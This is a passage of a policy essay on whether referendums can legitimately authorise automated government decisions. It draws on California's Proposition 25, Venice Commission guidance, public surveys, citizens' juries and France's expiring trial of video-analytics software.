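People in Britain have come to expect referendums on sovereignty and some major constitutional changes, as Meg Russell of University College London told MPs in the Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2018). They might well expect one on a plan to let a machine set benefits policy with nobody able to overrule it. They probably would not expect one on the hardship ministry's rule if it was readable and the minister had adopted it and could suspend it. Parliament already lets ministers decide how their staff process claims, and few people would want a national vote on each change to that process.

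Supporters can also point to politicians' conflict of interest. In the laboratory experiment on delegation, people escaped punishment more easily when they handed a task to a machine than when they handed it to a person. A minister who expects the same from voters has a personal reason that the public does not share for approving a system. But a minister who wants to avoid blame might find a referendum even more useful than an algorithm. Russell warned against treating referendums as quick fixes, and said it was slightly unfair to give the public difficult questions that politicians do not know how to resolve.

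People might also accept a system more readily if they had a say in it. Engel describes an experiment in which participants earned money through a tedious task and owed 30% of it in tax, which went to organisations on a list of ten. By default, chance determined who received the money, but participants could pay for a say in the choice. The more influence they could have, the more they paid for it and the more honestly they paid their tax. However, most of them expected the others to choose organisations that they liked too, and Engel concludes that they wanted influence mainly to get the result they preferred. If voters are similar, a referendum may do little to reconcile the losing side to a system it dislikes.

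### California's Proposition 25

California's legislature passed Senate Bill 10 in 2018 to abolish cash bail, which lets people leave jail before trial if they can pay a deposit or pay a company to guarantee one. Under the replacement described in KQED's *Voters Reject Proposition 25, Preserving Cash Bail in California*, the authorities would have automatically released most people arrested for misdemeanours and kept people accused of violent crimes in jail. In less serious felony cases, a judge would have made the final decision with the help of a risk assessment. The law therefore followed the middle view and did not let a machine make the decisions.

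The law would also have destroyed the bail companies' business. The companies gathered enough signatures to force a referendum, which put the law on hold until November 2020. According to VentureBeat's *Californians reject Prop 25 push to replace cash bail with algorithms*, the industry also largely financed the campaign against the law. About 56% of voters chose to strike it down.

Some opponents objected strongly to the algorithms. *California Voters Reject Proposition to Mandate Pretrial Risk Assessment Use* (2020), by the privacy group EPIC, said research had shown that such tools encode biases based on race, age, ethnicity and socioeconomic status. In the Los Angeles Times' *Prop. 25, which would have abolished California’s cash bail system, is rejected* (2020), community organisers said the law would "automate racial profiling", but in the same statement they also objected to giving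 judges unchecked power and probation departments more money. The president of the NAACP's California conference signed the official argument against the law.

Civil rights groups were divided over the law. The Advancement Project supported it because it expected about half of the people in jail awaiting trial to go free, and because cash bail falls hardest on Black defendants, as JURIST's *California rejects proposition to end cash bail* (2020) reports. Both sides worried about racial injustice but disagreed about whether the algorithm or the existing system was worse. Other opponents thought the law too lenient, and one quoted in California Globe's *Proposition 25 Fails At Polls* dismissed it as a "simple risk assessment honor system".

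The result therefore cannot show what Californians thought of the algorithms. Suppose 40 of every 100 voters liked the whole law, 30 objected only to ending cash bail, and 30 objected only to the algorithm. Ending cash bail and using the algorithm would each have 70% support, yet the law would lose by 60 to 40 if everyone who disliked any part of it voted no. The same result was also possible if most voters hated the algorithm but some of them voted yes because they hated cash bail even more. Many voters may not have considered the algorithm at all. *Referendum on Law That Replaced Money Bail with System Based on Public* (the official record of the 2020 proposition) reproduces the proposition's summary, which called the replacement a "system based on public safety and flight risk" and did not mention an algorithm.

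The vote did not remove the algorithms either. VentureBeat notes that many Californian counties already used risk assessment tools, and the referendum only stopped the state from making them compulsory. People who voted no to keep computers out of the courts helped keep cash bail but did not achieve their aim.

California's courts have since changed the bail system. In *In re Humphrey* (2021), the state's Supreme Court held that judges may not keep someone in jail only because he cannot afford bail. They must consider what he can pay and whether other conditions would be enough. In October 2023, the Los Angeles County court stopped requiring cash bail before the first hearing for most people arrested for less serious offences. These changes addressed some of the injustice that had led to Senate Bill 10 without making a risk score compulsory across the state. The 2020 referendum had offered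 voters only cash bail or compulsory algorithms, which left out other possible reforms.

### What a single vote cannot settle

The Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's legal advisory body, sets out a rule of "unity of content" in its *Revised Code of Good Practice on Referendums* (2022). The parts of a question must have an intrinsic connection, so that nobody has to accept or refuse unrelated measures together. *The Principle of Clarity of the Referendum Question* explains that without this rule, a package can carry through measures that only a minority supports.

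Proposition 25 would arguably have passed this test. A state that abolishes cash bail needs another way to decide whom to detain, so the two parts belonged together. But voters' opinions of the two parts were still hard to separate. Most laws on machine-made decisions will pose the same difficulty, because they also change who gets help, who goes to jail or how long people wait.

Software also changes after a vote. Under the Council of Europe's code, when voters accept a provision in a binding referendum, nobody should revise it by another method for a certain period. This protects voters from a parliament that wants to ignore them, but it works badly for a decision rule. If voters had approved every line of the hardship rule, the ministry could not correct it after rents doubled without holding another vote. If they had approved only the use of "an automated system", the ministry could replace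 the rule a month later with one they had never seen. Senate Bill 10 took the looser approach and allowed tools from a list that the state's Judicial Council would approve.

A better referendum would set limits that can stay the same when the rule changes. Voters could approve a law that lets software grant hardship claims but never refuse them, requires the ministry to publish every version of the rule with its error rates, and names an official who can suspend the rule. The ministry could then correct the rule within those limits. Voters would still rely on someone to check whether each new version stayed within them.

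A referendum's effect on minorities is harder to fix. Suppose officers wrongly refuse 4% of 100,000 claimants. A new rule cuts this to 2% for 95,000 of them but raises it to 20% for the other 5,000, who have recently left a partner. Wrongful refusals fall from 4,000 to 2,900, and most claimants benefit, but 800 more of those 5,000 people lose money they should have received. A majority could understand this rule fully and still vote for it out of self-interest. People who never expect to claim a hardship grant could also outvote everyone who does.

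Parliaments also decide by majority and have passed many laws that hurt small groups, but a parliamentary committee can hear from people who have left violent homes and add an exception for them before a law passes. Voters in a referendum can only accept or reject the final text. The UK's Independent Commission on Referendums, which Russell's research unit set up, warned in 2018 that a majority vote may be inappropriate for questions that affect minority rights (summary republished by Sceptical Scot, 2018). Alan Renwick, the commission's research director, told MPs that a polarised campaign can be very hard on vulnerable people whose rights are under debate. This would apply to claimants whom a campaign portrayed as potential fraudsters.

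### Can voters answer for a machine's errors?

Suppose voters approve the hardship rule and it wrongly refuses a thousand families. Taxpayers, including those who voted no, would pay any compensation, as they would without a referendum. If a minister said that the public must accept the consequences because it chose the system, she would be right that the public would pay, but the vote would not be the reason.

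Voters cannot be accountable in the way an official is, because nobody can question them or impose consequences on them. The ballot is secret, and the Council of Europe's code makes secrecy a duty for voters as well as a right. A family affected by the rule could not find out who voted for it, let alone ask why. Parliament cannot dismiss the electorate either. Each voter also has almost no control over the result, because one vote among millions is hardly ever decisive.

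Some voters might still deserve moral blame. Someone who knew that the rule would fail people leaving violent homes, and supported it anyway to save a little tax, did something wrong even if her vote made no difference. But she could know this only if the ministry had measured the errors and published them honestly. If the ministry had hidden the errors or never checked for them, it would be at fault, and voters who relied on its figures would have a good excuse.

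A patient who signs a consent form accepts the risks the surgeon explained, but does not take the blame if the surgeon is careless. Approval by referendum should have the same limits. It is also weaker than a patient's consent, because a majority gives it partly on behalf of others, including claimants who voted no and those too young to vote.

Voters can therefore authorise a system, but the people who run it keep their duties. Under the division of duties set out earlier, the legislature answers for whether a machine may make a certain kind of decision. A binding referendum would move part of that choice to voters, whom nobody can hold to account. The minister would still answer for the rule's aim and its continued use, and the agency for its accuracy and legality. Parliament could say so in the law it put to voters, so that no minister could later use the result as an excuse.

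### Conditions for a sound vote

Both the Venice Commission and the UK commission want referendums to work alongside parliaments rather than bypass them. The UK commission mainly advised holding a referendum after parliament has passed the law in question, so that voters know exactly what will happen if they approve it. Where that is impossible, the government should publish a detailed plan and say in advance what will happen if it cannot deliver the plan. A vote on whether "AI should decide benefits" would go against this advice, because ministers would have to work out afterwards which benefits voters had meant and whether an officer could still overrule the machine.

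The Council of Europe's code also requires a clear question that does not suggest an answer. An impartial body should check the question and send voters balanced information well before polling day. Campaigners must disclose their funding, including help in kind, before the vote. The proposal must comply with human rights and other higher law, so a majority could not authorise a rule that unlawfully discriminated. If citizens request the vote, parliament should be able to give its opinion.

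For balanced information about the hardship rule, voters would need to know not only its 92% agreement with officers but also how many families it wrongly refuses compared with officers, which groups it serves worst, how long people wait now, and who can correct a mistake. Most of these figures come from tests that a ministry should run before relying on the rule at all, so a government that cannot supply them is not ready to hold a referendum.

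California's vote met some of these conditions, since the legislature had already passed the law and its legal effect was clear. But an industry with money at stake had paid to put the law on the ballot and to campaign against it. The UK commission opposed letting ordinary voters call referendums partly because small, well-funded groups elsewhere had often exploited that power. Under the Council of Europe's code, citizens may request referendums, but private payment for collecting signatures should normally be banned. This rule is more attractive than a ban on all such referendums, which would also stop claimants from challenging a law that harmed them.

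Passing the law first does not guarantee a good debate either. In 2011 Britain voted on a new electoral system that parliament had already set out in detail. Russell thought the process unsatisfactory because there had been little public discussion beforehand and few reformers had been campaigning for that system. Voters may also use a referendum to punish a prime minister, so if an unpopular government held a vote on its benefits software, the result could reflect opinions of the government more than opinions of the software.

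A referendum would also be wise only if people knew what parliament would do with the result. In Jersey, 26% of registered voters took part in a 2013 referendum on reforming the island's assembly, and the assembly then declined to carry out the winning option. The Jersey Referendum Commission's *Referendums in Jersey* (2026) advises politicians to consider beforehand whether enough people will vote, whether they will understand the consequences, and what the assembly will enact. An advisory vote on machine-made decisions would give the system little authority if the government could ignore the result.

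### What surveys can add

Pollsters can ask about the machine, the policy and the safeguards separately, while a referendum combines opinions on all three. In June 2025, the Pew Research Center asked just over 5,000 American adults how big a role AI should play in various tasks. About 70% thought it should play at least a small role in searching for fraud in government benefits claims. That is a much weaker endorsement than agreeing to let AI refuse a claim, because "at least a small role" would cover a program that picks out files for an officer to read. The question also did not mention people whom the program wrongly accused.

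In Britain, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute surveyed about 3,500 people for *How do people feel about AI?* (2025). 72% said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% about two years earlier. Fewer than one in five had heard of AI being used to assess eligibility for welfare. This is a serious problem for a referendum on this use of AI, because many voters would first learn about it from a campaign advertisement.

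People's answers would also depend on how much a human is involved in the decisions. In *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines* (2023), Hermstrüwer and Langenbach described government decisions about policing, school admissions and the placement of refugees, and varied how much of each decision a machine made. People thought decisions fairest when a machine made a prediction and a human was heavily involved, and least fair when a machine decided alone. Engel cites this study among recent evidence that attitudes to AI depend on context and that better design can change them. So a government could probably get a majority for or against "AI in benefits" by choosing which version to describe. The study shows only what people find fair, and earlier evidence suggests that human involvement often adds less than people suppose.

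### Citizens' juries, pilots and expiry dates

Citizens' assemblies and juries are meant to show what people think after learning about a subject. Organisers choose members who resemble the wider population, give them evidence from several sides and let them discuss it. Renwick helped to run one on Brexit. A polling company asked people in a large survey whether they would take part, and the organisers selected members by age, sex, class, region and 2016 referendum vote. The members met over two weekends, and campaigners from both sides of the referendum sat on the advisory board. The chairman of the MPs' committee called the method "the antithesis of popular democracy". Renwick replied that assemblies allow good public discussion of major issues, and that nobody wanted them to replace existing ways of making decisions. Later in the hearing, he said that they should only ever advise, partly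 because of doubts about whether they can be fully representative.

*Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer et al., 2021) reports on two British citizens' juries of 18 people, each of which met for five days. The jurors compared AI systems that were more accurate but harder to explain with others that were less accurate but easier to explain, a choice that also matters for inferred rules. They preferred accuracy for diagnosing strokes and matching kidneys to patients. For recruitment and criminal justice, they valued an explanation at least as much as accuracy. A single national vote on "AI decisions" would not have shown this difference, which is among the most useful things the public could tell a government. But 36 people are a small sample, and they were judging imaginary systems, with no claim of their own at stake.

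A jury could also help with choices that data can't settle, such as how much worse it is to wrongly refuse a needy family than to wrongly pay a family that doesn't qualify. Its members could hear from claimants as well as officers, and parliament could then debate their answer. Before Ireland's 2018 referendum on abortion, a citizens' assembly similarly sent recommendations to a parliamentary committee, and voters then decided on a specific constitutional change. Oregon uses small panels of citizens to deliberate and write information for other voters before a ballot. A panel like this might help people who had never heard of automated welfare decisions.

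Parliament could also pass a law that permits a trial and then lapses. France did this in 2023, before the Paris Olympics, for software that scans camera footage for signs of danger, such as a sudden crowd movement. The law banned facial recognition in the trial, required an evaluation and set an expiry date of 31 March 2025. The evaluation found that the software's performance varied considerably between uses and places. In April 2025 the Constitutional Council struck down a first attempt to extend the trial, because the extension had too little connection with the bill that contained it. The expiry date meant that the government needed parliament's permission to continue, but it still wanted to do so despite the mixed results.

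For the hardship rule, a permission that expired unless parliament renewed it would avoid one dispute that a referendum creates, about whether voters had approved software written three years after the vote. The trial would also produce evidence that does not yet exist about appeals, wrongful refusals and claimants' behaviour. If a government still wanted a referendum, it would be sensible to hold it at the renewal, when voters could judge the system by its record and some of the officers who used to decide the claims would still be there.
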